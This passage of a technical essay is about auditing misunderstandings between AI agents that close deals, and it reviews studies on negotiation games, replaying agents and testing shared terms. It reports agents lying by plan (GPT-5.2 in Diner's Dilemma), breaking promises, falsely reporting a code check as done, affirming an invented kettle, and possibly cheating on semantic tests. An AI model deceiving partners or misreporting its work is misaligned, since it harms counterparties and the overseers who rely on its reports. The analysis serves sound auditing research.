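| Model | F1, giver's map only | F1, both maps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.936 | about 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.955 | about 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.903 | about 0.43 |

The two columns measure performance on different questions, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that having the right perspective matters more than having every perspective. With only the giver's map, the model had to decide whether the expression was underspecified on that map, and the correct answer was yes whenever the map had two landmarks with that name. That was true of all 100 difficult expressions and none of the controls, so a model could have scored perfectly by looking for repeated names on the map, without reading the conversation. With both maps, the model had to decide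 whether the two people meant the same landmark, which depends on everything they had said.

The answer key also made the results with both maps look worse than they were. It counted only flags on the 43 misunderstandings as correct, so flagging a pending expression lowered a model's score. Qwen3.6 flagged about 50 of the 57 pending expressions (88%). An auditor would hardly object to these flags, since the follower couldn't connect the expressions to anything. The misses are more worrying, because with both maps Qwen3.6 caught only 51% of the real misunderstandings and GPT-5 only 35%.

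The second test is much closer to the procedure for the filter deal. A model identified the landmark from the giver's map alone, then from the follower's map alone, and the expression was flagged if the two answers differed. Zhu and colleagues compared this with showing the model both maps, and counted how many later repairs each method had flagged in advance. A repair here meant that the two people became aligned within the next five expressions. There were only 13:

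| Model | Repairs flagged, both maps | Repairs flagged, one map at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 5 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| GPT-5 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

This is encouraging for the smaller model, but for GPT-5 the advantage is only one case. Gemma-4-31B with separate maps also leads GPT-5 with both by one case, which Zhu and colleagues present as a small model beating a frontier one. Even a perfect 13 out of 13 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%.

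The paper also doesn't report how many false alarms this test raised. That number matters because a method that flagged all 200 expressions would also have caught every repair. The paper's other measure, a "detection-to-repair rate" of 0.302, doesn't account for false alarms, because it is the 13 flagged repairs divided by the 43 misunderstandings.

Using repairs as the target is another limitation, because the people in these 13 cases sorted out the problem themselves, while an auditor is looking for cases where nobody did. At least 30 of the 43 misunderstandings had no repair within the window, and the paper does not report how many of these each method flagged. The case for separating the sides therefore rests on these small results and on evidence that judges are biased when they see both maps. That is probably enough to prefer separating them, since it costs little more, but not enough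 to predict how many mismatches it will find.

### Checking messages against each agent's picture of the world

An auditor can also check, for each thing a message refers to, whether each agent had it on record when the message was sent. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, did this with two simulated household robots that had to find and move objects. Each robot kept a private graph of the rooms, furniture and objects it had observed.

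Whenever a message contained an object's identifier, such as "toy_pineapple_0", software looked for it in both graphs as they stood just before the message. In one setup, sending a message used up a step that the robot could have spent acting. In the other, messages were free. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlling the robots, the mentions divided as follows:

| Who had the object on record | Messages cost a step | Messages were free |
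|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 110 | 95 |
| Sender only | 59 | 31 |
| Receiver only | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 337 | 245 |
| Total | 511 | 375 |

About two-thirds of the mentions referred to objects that neither robot had observed. Some of these objects were invented, and others were expected as part of a plan but had not been found yet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents, but the method does not depend on the model.

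In one episode, two robots had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then place them on a chair in the dining room. The simulated house never contained a kettle, but at the first step one robot announced that the kettle was already in the entryway, while the other wrote that it couldn't find one. A step later the second robot confirmed that the kettle had been moved, and the first wrote that it didn't know where the kettle was. They eventually agreed on the false version, and the second robot later announced that it had retrieved the kettle and was placing it on the chair. The pair completed none of the task, whereas robots working without messages completed 83% of it. By the end the transcript looks like agreement, but checking the first announcement against either robot's graph would have shown immediately that it was false.

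But the software missed this case because the robots wrote "electric kettle" and never used an identifier. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-4.1-mini reread 60 messages, the model found 206 references, while the identifier search had found 63. With free messages, the search caught only 15% of the references the model found.

They also measured how far the robots' pictures of the world overlapped. If $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the sets of things each robot has either observed or received in a message, the overlap is

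$$\frac{|B_0 \cap B_1|}{|B_0 \cup B_1|}.$$

They subtracted the same ratio for direct observations alone to isolate what the messages had added. When sending a message used up a step, the result was −0.15, so communication seemed to make the two robots' pictures of the world less alike. When they left out objects that neither robot had observed, the result was +0.19. Part of the negative figure comes from the definition. An object named in a message enters the receiver's set but not the sender's, so mentioning an unobserved object adds a difference between the sets until the receiver mentions it back, even if both robots believe the object exists. The measure also assumes that a robot believes everything it is told.

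The categories apply fairly well to commercial deals. A term that only the sender has on record, such as last year's 60-day payment terms, points to a presupposition that the other side doesn't share. A term that neither side has on record may be an invention. A term that both sides have on record can still be misunderstood. Each identifier in the simulator belongs to one object, but two firms can use the same code, such as F7, for different contents, so the auditor still has to compare the entries.

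### Replaying an agent

If a firm has saved enough of an agent's state, an auditor can restart the agent from the moment the deal closed. This requires the same model, instructions, memory and settings. It also requires the tool results from the original run, because live tools would return today's item list, which the firm may have corrected since the deal. The auditor should also keep any mention of the dispute out of the agent's context.

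It is often better to let the restarted agent take its next ordinary step than to ask it probe questions, because a question might suggest a reading to it. If the buyer's agent raises a purchase order for 400 boxes, the order shows how the agent read the agreement.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single replay is only one sample. Settings can reduce this variation. Zhu and colleagues made their open models always choose the most likely next token. They ran GPT-5 at its default setting and stored the exact model fingerprint with each of its answers. Always choosing the most likely token makes replays more repeatable, but it hides how close the agent came to a different reading. If the agent ran with random variation in February, its replays should too.

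An auditor can then compare the variation within each side with the difference between the sides. Let $p_b(v)$ be the share of the buyer's replays that give the answer $v$, and $p_s(v)$ the share of the supplier's. The chance that two random replays disagree is

$$1 - \sum_v p_b(v)^2$$

for two from the buyer's side and

$$1 - \sum_v p_b(v)\,p_s(v)$$

for one from each side. Suppose 18 of 20 buyer replays expect 4,000 filters and two expect 400, while all 20 supplier replays expect 400. Two buyer replays disagree 18% of the time, but a buyer replay and a supplier replay disagree 90% of the time. Random variation can't explain a gap of that size. If both figures had been close to 18%, the auditor would have found an agent with an unstable reading and no good evidence of a mismatch.

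Replays show what an agent with that state tends to do, which may differ from what it did at the time. Even if the buyer's agent had expected 4,000 in all 20 replays, the true rate at which it expects 4,000 could still be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. Where a replay conflicts with an order that the agent entered in February, the order is better evidence. If the model's provider has retired the model, a replay on its successor tests a different agent.

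### Records that firms will not share

Firms that won't hand over a complete log can still compare readings. Each firm runs the reconstruction on its own files and gives the auditor only its answers and the one record that supports each answer. The buyer would disclose the line of its item list about boxes of ten and keep its instructions private. AP2 follows a similar principle, under which an agent must reveal only the user's limits that a merchant or payment firm needs to check the purchase.

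Each firm can send the auditor a hash of its answers and reveal the answers only after both hashes have arrived, so that neither can adjust its answers to suit the other's. Someone could discover a short answer like "400" by hashing guesses, so each firm should add a long random string to its answers before hashing them. AP2 guards against such guessing by requiring a form of signature that makes the checkout's hash unpredictable. Firms could also exchange hashes of their records on the day they close a deal. A matching hash would later prove that the item list hadn't changed, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had used that list or that the firm had no other list.

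These methods work only if the records still exist. AP2 sets no rules on how long companies must keep mandates and receipts or how others can retrieve them. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. According to Stuff, it would not expressly require records that link up across companies. Stuff also reports that a draft concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later work. For now, two firms that want to be able to reconstruct a deal must agree on which records to keep, how long to keep them, and who may request them.

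If one firm refuses to disclose anything, the auditor can still report on how the other understood the agreement. The buyer's records can establish that it expected 4,000 filters by 31 March, but not what the supplier expected. A delivery of 400 filters in April would strongly suggest that the supplier had read the agreement differently.

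## Telling a hidden mismatch from other failures between agents

Suppose the supplier delivers the filters on 20 April. The buyer sees a broken promise, but several different causes could have left the same six messages and the same late delivery. The supplier's records tell them apart:

| What went wrong | What the supplier's records would show |
|---|---|
| Hidden mismatch | 30 April as the last day, both before and after the deal closed |
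| Lie | 31 March as the buyer's date, and a plan to ship in April that predates "The end of the quarter is fine" |
| Broken promise | 31 March as the last day, then a decision in late March to send the stock to a customer who pays more |
| Forgetting | 31 March in the session that closed the deal, but no date in the session that scheduled the delivery |
| Bad reasoning | 31 March as the last day, and a 30-day production run starting on 10 March that the agent expected to finish in time |
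| Missing information | 31 March as the last day, and no notice that the warehouse would close for the last week of March |

The remedies differ too. A penalty for lateness won't help when a supplier believes it is ten days early because it understands "quarter" differently from the buyer, and defining "quarter" won't stop a supplier from selling promised stock to somebody else.

### Six questions in order

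An auditor can separate these causes by working through six questions:

1. Did the parties settle the point at all? The transcript decides this. If neither agent raised it, as with return freight, the deal has a gap.
2. Did their readings differ when the deal closed? Each side's separate answers to probe questions decide this, or its records from that day. If the readings differ and the messages don't show it, the auditor has found a hidden mismatch.
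3. Did each party do what its own reading required? Here the auditor ignores the other side's reading. A supplier that read 30 April and delivered on 20 April kept its promise as it understood it.
4. If a party departed from its own reading, had it planned to before it gave its word? A plan that predates the promise points to a lie.
5. If it had no such plan, what did it have in front of it when it acted? An agent whose context no longer held the agreement forgot it. One that considered the agreement and chose something else broke it. One that tried to comply but got a sum or a step wrong reasoned badly.
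6. If both parties kept a deal that turned out badly, what would have improved it? The auditor can rerun the negotiation with the missing facts supplied. If the deal gets better, the parties lacked information. If an agent still fails when it has every fact and no partner to deal with, it reasons badly.

The readings in question 2 must be the ones the agents held at the closing. A supplier that has since forgotten the date may give a wrong one when asked in April, and its answer will look like a misreading. The auditor also shouldn't stop at the first cause found, because a failure can have more than one. A supplier that read the deadline as 30 April and delivered in May misread the buyer's date and also missed its own.

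### A negotiation game

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, built a game in which several of these failures occur and can be told apart to some extent. Two agents share a pool of resources, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has a budget, a private scratchpad and three private projects, such as one that turns two units of stone into six points. They exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases independently. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, both score nothing for that round.

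Each game lasts four rounds. The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted, whether one agent lost its memory between rounds, and whether the projects changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in every pairing, including against themselves, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. All three models are now well behind the leading ones.

Demand exceeded supply in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when the agents' goals conflicted most and 6.9% when they were fully compatible. Three comparisons help explain these failures and the milder ones, in which the agents settled for a poor split.

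In one comparison, each model worked alone, saw both agents' projects, and had one attempt at finding the best joint allocation. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that all three models solved, so the puzzles themselves were not too hard. However, this test served only to select scenarios, and an agent that solves a puzzle laid out in one prompt may still make mistakes when it has to collect the same facts from a conversation.

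In another test, pairs of the same model earned much less when they couldn't exchange messages. When their goals conflicted most, they earned 18.0% of the best possible joint reward without messages and 63.2% with them. When their goals were fully compatible, they earned 56.8% without messages and 87.2% with them.

In the comparison that matters most for an auditor, Yao and colleagues disclosed both agents' projects in full before the agents started talking. They ran it for 120 games with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. A judge model labelled each round, and its labels included *misaligned mental models* (incompatible beliefs about the rules, the resources or each other's projects) and *agreement abandonment* (an agent stating what it would do and then doing something else without warning).

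| | Usual game | All projects disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand exceeded supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint reward, as a share of the best possible | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Agreement abandonment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

### Why disclosure separates the two

Disclosure removes false beliefs about the other agent's projects (misaligned models). If those beliefs had caused agents to abandon their agreements, abandonment should have fallen with them. Each column covers 480 rounds. Misaligned models fell from about 180 rounds to 5, but abandoned agreements fell only from about 71 to 66, so an agent can know what its partner needs and still fail to do what it said it would.

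Some of the separation comes from the labels, though, because the judge's instructions exclude misunderstandings about what a commitment meant from "agreement abandonment". The commitments were also very simple, and one like "I'll take 5 stone" is hard to misread. By contrast, a supplier that ships 400 single filters may seem to abandon an agreement that it is following exactly as written.

The design of the game probably also contributed to the fall to 1.0%. Both agents' projects were named project_a, project_b and project_c. In Yao and colleagues' example of misaligned models, one agent says that project_c takes two units of stone, and the other insists that it takes five of gold and one of wood. Each is right about its own list. As with "unit", one name had two referents, but here the agents said enough to expose the clash and then argued about who had the rules right. Showing both lists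 side by side in the prompt would settle that argument immediately.

The judge's labels are also only moderately reliable. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.53 for misaligned models and 0.63 for abandonment. By the published rates, the judge and the human labels differed on 9 of the 40 rounds for misaligned models and on 5 for abandonment. Three of the nine rounds the judge flagged for abandonment had no such flag from the human labels. If false flags like these are equally common with and without disclosure, they make abandonment look steadier than it is. Chance could also move the abandonment rate by four or five points. Neither problem comes close to explaining the drop in misunderstanding from 37.5% to 1.0%, so that effect is much better established than the lack of any effect on abandonment.

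Across all 720 games, the judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where demand exceeded supply and in 7.4% of the rounds with the best outcome. It found misaligned models in 38.8% of the first group and 17.1% of the second. A round could have both labels.

Even with everything disclosed, some agents also stopped looking for a better deal, though they understood each other and kept their word. When a pair had reached a poor but workable split, it repeated that split unchanged 23.1% of the time in the usual game and 46.7% of the time with full disclosure. An auditor would discover this failure at question 6.

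### What one label can hide

"Agreement abandonment" covers several of the causes in the supplier's table, and the agents' scratchpads show which is which.

In one game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted. The agent then recalculated its purchase and bought 2 stone and 10 wood, so the pair asked for 12 wood from a pool of 10. Yao and colleagues call this amnesia, though the agent's scratchpad still noted that the partner had probably taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed". It no longer included the limit on wood.

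In another game, an agent promised to take 6 stone and some gold. Its partner agreed and submitted a purchase that included 4 stone. The agent then noticed that 10 stone would earn it 27 points, announced the change too late to matter, and took all 10. It wrote in its scratchpad that this was "much better than splitting stone", so it knew about the split and chose against it. It also wrote that the partner could still get its stone, although none would be left. The failure was a broken promise combined with bad reasoning, and both agents scored zero.

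A third agent told its partner that it was leaning towards fiber and then bought mostly silicon. It had just complained privately that its partner had lied to it in the previous round. This looks more like retaliation than forgetfulness, though the published scratchpad lines don't show when it chose silicon.

### Forgetting or misreading

An agent that acts on the wrong terms may have lost the agreed terms or misunderstood them. A simple test is to give it the agreed terms again, which should correct its behavior if it had lost them but not if it misunderstands them.

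In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on conversations between a model and a simulated user. They reinterpreted a 2025 result by Philippe Laban and colleagues, who gave models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Performance dropped by about 30% when the instruction came in pieces. Laban and colleagues concluded that models make assumptions too early, keep relying on them and become unreliable.

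Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. When a request is incomplete, a model fills the gaps with what an average user would probably mean. The simulated users don't correct wrong guesses, so the model takes their next message as approval. The argument splits a model's performance into two factors:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C),$$

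where $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is a possible intent and $R$ is the response. The factor $P(R \mid I)$ describes how the model carries out a task once it knows what the user wants, and $P(I \mid C)$ describes how it works that out from the conversation. A drop in performance could come from either one.

To improve the second factor alone, the researchers added a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. Another model wrote the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks.

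| Average score | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.9 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| Instruction in pieces | 53.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| In pieces, with a mediator | 73.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |

They then tested whether forgetting was the cause by giving GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them when needed. Its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. The model mostly had the facts already but used them wrongly, which is good evidence that forgetting was not the main cause.

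The case for misreading over Laban's explanation, that the model gets stuck on its own early guess, is weaker. In the example the researchers print, one of the mediator's rules is to ignore everything the assistant said earlier. This would help a stuck model even if it understood the user perfectly, so the mediator's success is consistent with both explanations. The two may also overlap, since an early wrong guess about what somebody wants is a misreading, and it lasts longer if the model keeps relying on it.

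The researchers also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That may be true when real users leave things out, but in this benchmark the user has supplied all the information by the end. The filter deal is harder in this respect because no rewriting of its six messages could recover the number of filters in the buyer's box.

### Lies and changes of mind

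Proving that an agent lied takes evidence of what it planned before it made the promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded what each agent privately planned, what it announced and what it did in every round of each game. An agent had intended to mislead if its plan conflicted with its announcement and it followed the plan, but it had changed its mind if the plan matched the announcement and only the action differed. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played six games for ten rounds each.

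The same model could lie in one game and change its mind in another. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all of them do better if everybody orders the cheap one. Playing with copies of itself, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time, and it had planned at least 96% of these breaks. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's past lies that it lied this time. The plans, like other written reasoning, may also not reveal what drove the model's choice.

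A gap between what an agent plans and what it announces doesn't prove that it is trying to gain at another agent's expense. Llama agents playing each other in the Diner's Dilemma broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered the expensive dish, averaged 2.00.

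### Whether a statement binds

Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in one group and found large, lasting differences in payoff. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. Across all the mixed groups, gaps reached 5.00 points. When the Llama agent spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcement, its payoffs fell to 0.23 with the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents.

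Their explanation is that the models differ on whether an announcement commits the speaker. Llama behaves as though "I'll order the cheap dish" does, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as *cheap talk*, the game theorists' term for statements that don't bind the speaker or directly affect anyone's payoff. If so, this is an unusual hidden mismatch, because the agents agree on what the words say but not on whether they are a promise. The filter deal could have gone wrong in the same way if the supplier's agent had meant "The end of the quarter is fine" as a forecast and the buyer's agent had taken it as a guarantee.

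The evidence for this reading is indirect, and the all-Llama groups cast doubt on it. Those agents ordered the cheap dish almost every round even though the others kept announcing the expensive one. A model that orders the cheap dish whatever anyone announces would lose to GPT-5.2 and Claude in the same way, without believing their announcements. It would also be odd for a model to treat announcements as binding while breaking 98.4% of its own. A better test would be to change only the announcements and check whether Llama's orders changed with them.

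In a real deal, the auditor can test for a hidden mismatch by asking both agents a question such as whether the supplier may move the delivery date without the buyer's consent. If the buyer says no and the supplier says yes, they disagree about whether the date is binding, even if both recorded 31 March as the delivery date.

### Coding agents that talk and still collide

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a large study of software agents, shows how easily a mismatch can be mistaken for one agent's bad work. The researchers gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in real open-source code. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working in its own copy and exchanging messages freely. The researchers then merged the two versions and ran the tests for both features.

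Pairs of agents did far worse than one agent that built both features. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 in pairs (42% fewer), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 in pairs (45% fewer). The loss was 41% after adjusting for difficulty and pooling five models, though the paper's abstract gives 30% and its introduction gives around 50% for the two leading models. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success, whereas pairs in the negotiation game could barely function without it.

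Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned a cause to each:

| Cause | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other acted as if it weren't | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

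None of the three failures is a hidden mismatch. In an expectation failure, the recipient received a clear message but didn't act on it. A commitment failure could result from forgetting, lying or a bungled edit. In one example, an agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was done, but the merged program had no such check. The report was therefore false, but the missing check doesn't show whether the agent knew that.

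One of their case studies comes closer to a hidden mismatch. Two agents were extending a function that groups items, and one of the new settings controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The agents exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. One agent wrote the setting with a default of False, the other reported it as True, and neither noticed the conflict. They had agreed to include the setting without agreeing on what it would do. The researchers may have encouraged this by prompting the agents to prevent merge conflicts and coordinate by exact line numbers, without asking them to check values.

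This mismatch was visible in the conversation because the word "True" appeared in a message. Without such evidence, the study's labelling rules would have hidden it. When annotators analysed symptoms across all the failed runs, they could label something a coordination failure only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of it. If the only evidence was in the code, they had to record it as a fault in one agent's implementation. The rule sensibly limits speculation, but it also puts hidden mismatches in the wrong category. The 96% agreement between human experts and the GPT-5 annotator doesn't show that hidden mismatches were labelled correctly, because both followed the same rule.

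### What failure taxonomies can record

The main classification of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that human experts identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 tasks for an early version. The current version covers 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled the traces, and that the failures fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result.

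*ToMAS* (2026) describes misalignment between agents as a failure to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. That description is broad enough to include a hidden mismatch, but the specific labels within the group are narrower. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists one for failing to ask for clarification, where an agent goes ahead despite an ambiguity. Another is withholding information, which *LumiMAS* (2025) defines as a failure to share critical data. Both labels describe an omission by one agent rather than a difference in how two agents understood a term.

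*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case that does not map cleanly to any MAST label. It places the case closest to FM-2.4, which it describes as agents that "converge on different interpretations of the same target", but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* and *LumiMAS* both list FM-2.4 as withholding information.

A successor, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, does have a suitable label, "interpretation mismatch". Its taxonomy is based on 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered the same question and revised their answers after reading each other's. The study lists interpretation mismatch among the errors that agents correct most easily. But the labels rest on evidence in the trace, so only mismatches that surface can be counted, and those are much easier to correct. Debates also bring mismatches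 into the open because every agent writes out its answer and reasons before reading anyone else's, which agents closing a deal don't usually do.

The same study found *persistent wrong framing*, where a group sticks to a mistaken view of the question, in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Agents who all misread the question in the same way have no mismatch with each other, although the failure may look like a misunderstanding between them.

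To check the taxonomy's coverage, the researchers had people who hadn't seen it describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. Its detailed labels fitted 93.4% of the errors these people identified. This is a good result for errors that a reader can see in a trace, but the check didn't measure how well the taxonomy covers errors that a reader can't see.

Here is how the nearest label in each scheme would handle the filter deal:

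| Scheme | Nearest label | What an annotator with only the messages could do |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failing to ask for clarification | Apply it to "unit", but equally if both firms count single filters |
| MAST | Withholding information | Nothing, without knowing that the buyer's item list exists |
| CooperBench | Coordination failure | Nothing, because the conversation contains no evidence of one |
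| *Understanding Communication Failures* | Interpretation mismatch | Nothing, until one agent writes what it takes a unit to be |
| Negotiation game | Misaligned mental models | Nothing, until the parties' actions reveal incompatible assumptions |

Hidden mismatches are hard to tell from other failures mostly because annotators lack evidence, and only partly because of the choice of labels. When one company runs all the agents, its traces may include each agent's private context, and an annotator could then apply the label "interpretation mismatch" correctly. For deals between firms, an annotator rarely has both sides' records. Published counts of misunderstandings between agents therefore include only those that surfaced, so an auditor can't use them to determine how many stayed hidden.

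## Testing terms and restating the deal before it binds

Finding out in April why the filters came late doesn't undo the delay. Both mismatches already existed in mid-February, and the firms could have exposed them before the deal became binding. They could have tested whether their agents used the same words for the same things, had each agent restate what it expected to happen, or filled in explicit fields for units and dates.

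### Testing a term on shared events

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a test for single terms that draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea of *stimulus meaning*, the pattern of events to which somebody would or wouldn't apply a term. Two agents clearly have a practical problem if their patterns differ, even though philosophers dispute how much such patterns reveal about meaning.

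For "unit", an event could be a pallet holding 400 loose F7 filters, and the question could be whether this completes an order for 400 units. The supplier's agent would say yes and the buyer's agent would say no. The full test has five steps:

1. The auditor picks a set of events for the term and gives each one a fixed identifier.
2. Each agent judges separately whether the term applies to each event, answering yes, no or neutral. A ledger that nobody can secretly alter records every answer.
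3. The auditor counts the events on which at least one agent answered yes or no (*n*), those on which both did (*k*), and those on which one said yes and the other no (*c*, the contradictions).
4. From *c* and *k*, the auditor calculates *u*, an upper bound on the true contradiction rate.
5. The term passes if *u* is no higher than a chosen threshold and *k*/*n* is no lower than a chosen minimum.

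The agents then use only approved terms for decisions they have to agree on. They can still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages.

### How many events a term needs

An observed rate $\hat{p} = c/k$ can be low by luck, so the test uses the upper end of a Wilson interval, a standard estimate of a proportion from a sample:

$$u = \frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{k} + \dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{k}}.$$

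The value of *z* sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. With no contradictions, the formula reduces to $z^2/(k+z^2)$, which first drops below 5% at 52 events. A single contradiction raises the number of events needed to 87.

| Contradictions allowed | Events needed (Wilson) | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% passes | Events needed (exact binomial test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
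| One | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that an approved term's true rate is within the threshold with at least 95% probability, but the Wilson bound only approximates this guarantee. If two agents contradict each other on 5% of events, the chance of seeing no contradiction in 52 events is $0.95^{52}$, or 6.9%, which is above the 5% limit. Testing seven more events would bring the chance below 5%.

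An auditor also has to choose in advance how many events to test. Extending the test from 52 events to 87 after finding a contradiction gives a bad term two chances to pass. Under this procedure, a term with a true contradiction rate of 5% passes 10% of the time.

Even an exact test doesn't guarantee that 95% of the approved terms are good, because the share also depends on how many of the tested terms were bad. Suppose 80 of 100 terms have a true rate of 6% and the other 20 have a rate of 0.5%. With 52 events each, about three of the bad terms and 15 of the good ones would pass, so roughly one approved term in six would be over the limit.

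### Results in simulation and with small models

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 events to test the words, then 600 to measure disagreement.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement, all six terms | Disagreement, approved terms | Average number of terms approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| One differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
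| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The steady 2% is mostly noise the researchers added. They flipped 1% of each agent's yes and no answers at random, so even two agents with identical rules contradict each other about 2% of the time. The test therefore removed nearly all the disagreement caused by differences in meaning. With random meanings, though, it did so by approving nothing in 95 of 100 runs.

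The test also rejected more than a third of the terms when the agents were identical. A term with a harmless 2% noise rate gets through 52 events without a contradiction only 35% of the time. Such a term would need about 300 events to pass nine times in ten. A failed term may therefore just need a longer test.

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to moderate content by different standards. Two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed at a threshold of 6%. Disagreement on new events fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with those two. Two terms and 50 new events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% probably reflects only a couple of contradictions. The agents also could no longer use "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which they would seem to need to moderate anything. Firms would have to define the rejected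 terms and test them again.

### How an approved term can still fail

The contradiction rate is an average over the events the auditor picked, but a deal may depend on just one of them. Suppose the buyer stocks 60 products and lists only the F7 by the box. If the auditor picks products at random, "unit" has a true contradiction rate of 1.7% and a 42% chance of passing a test of 52 events. That approval would be statistically correct but useless for an order of F7s. Similarly, if the auditor only tried dates in February and March, the agents would agree completely on "by the end of the quarter". The auditor should pick events from the products and dates in the deal, including dates near the end of each firm's quarter.

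Agents can also disagree about what approved words mean in combination. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". Two firms could agree on "unit" and "delivered" but differ over whether a "price per delivered unit" includes freight. The limit also applies to each term separately, so the risk of at least one contradiction still grows with the number of terms.

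Neutral answers create a loophole because the test doesn't count a contradiction when only one agent takes a position. The simulations required both agents to take a position on only 10% of the relevant events. A term could meet that minimum if the agents agreed on 52 events and only one of them thought the term had a clear answer on the other 468. An auditor of contracts should set a much higher minimum.

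Approval also goes out of date when a firm updates its model or its records. In a simulation where one agent's use of a term changed after approval, disagreement on approved terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting the terms brought disagreement back to about 2% but shrank the approved vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5. The vocabulary recovered to 4.0 terms when the agent with fewer settled answers adopted the other's meaning. That may suit two agents in one company, but a buyer has little reason to accept the supplier's meaning just because the supplier uses the word more.

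The test covers one pair of agents at a time. If A contradicts B on 5% of events and B contradicts C on a different 5%, A and C can contradict each other on 10%. A group therefore needs a comparison for every pair, but each agent only has to judge the events once.

Finally, the agents have to answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that cheating would take several steps of planning, which they thought was probably beyond current systems. That is not a safe assumption now, because in Shi and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 planned nearly all of its broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. Unannounced tests and secret events would make cheating harder, as would checking an agent's answers against its firm's catalogue.

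### Restating consequences

Because a term test takes dozens of events, firms will probably reserve it for words they use repeatedly. A restatement takes one message from each side, but its value depends on what the agents restate.

Air traffic control offers good data on word-for-word repetition, because pilots read instructions back to the controller. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre. Pilots made nine read-back errors in response to 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77%), eight of which involved radio frequencies. Controllers missed two of the nine errors. A similar study from 1993 found an error rate of 0.76%, with 11% of the errors uncorrected.

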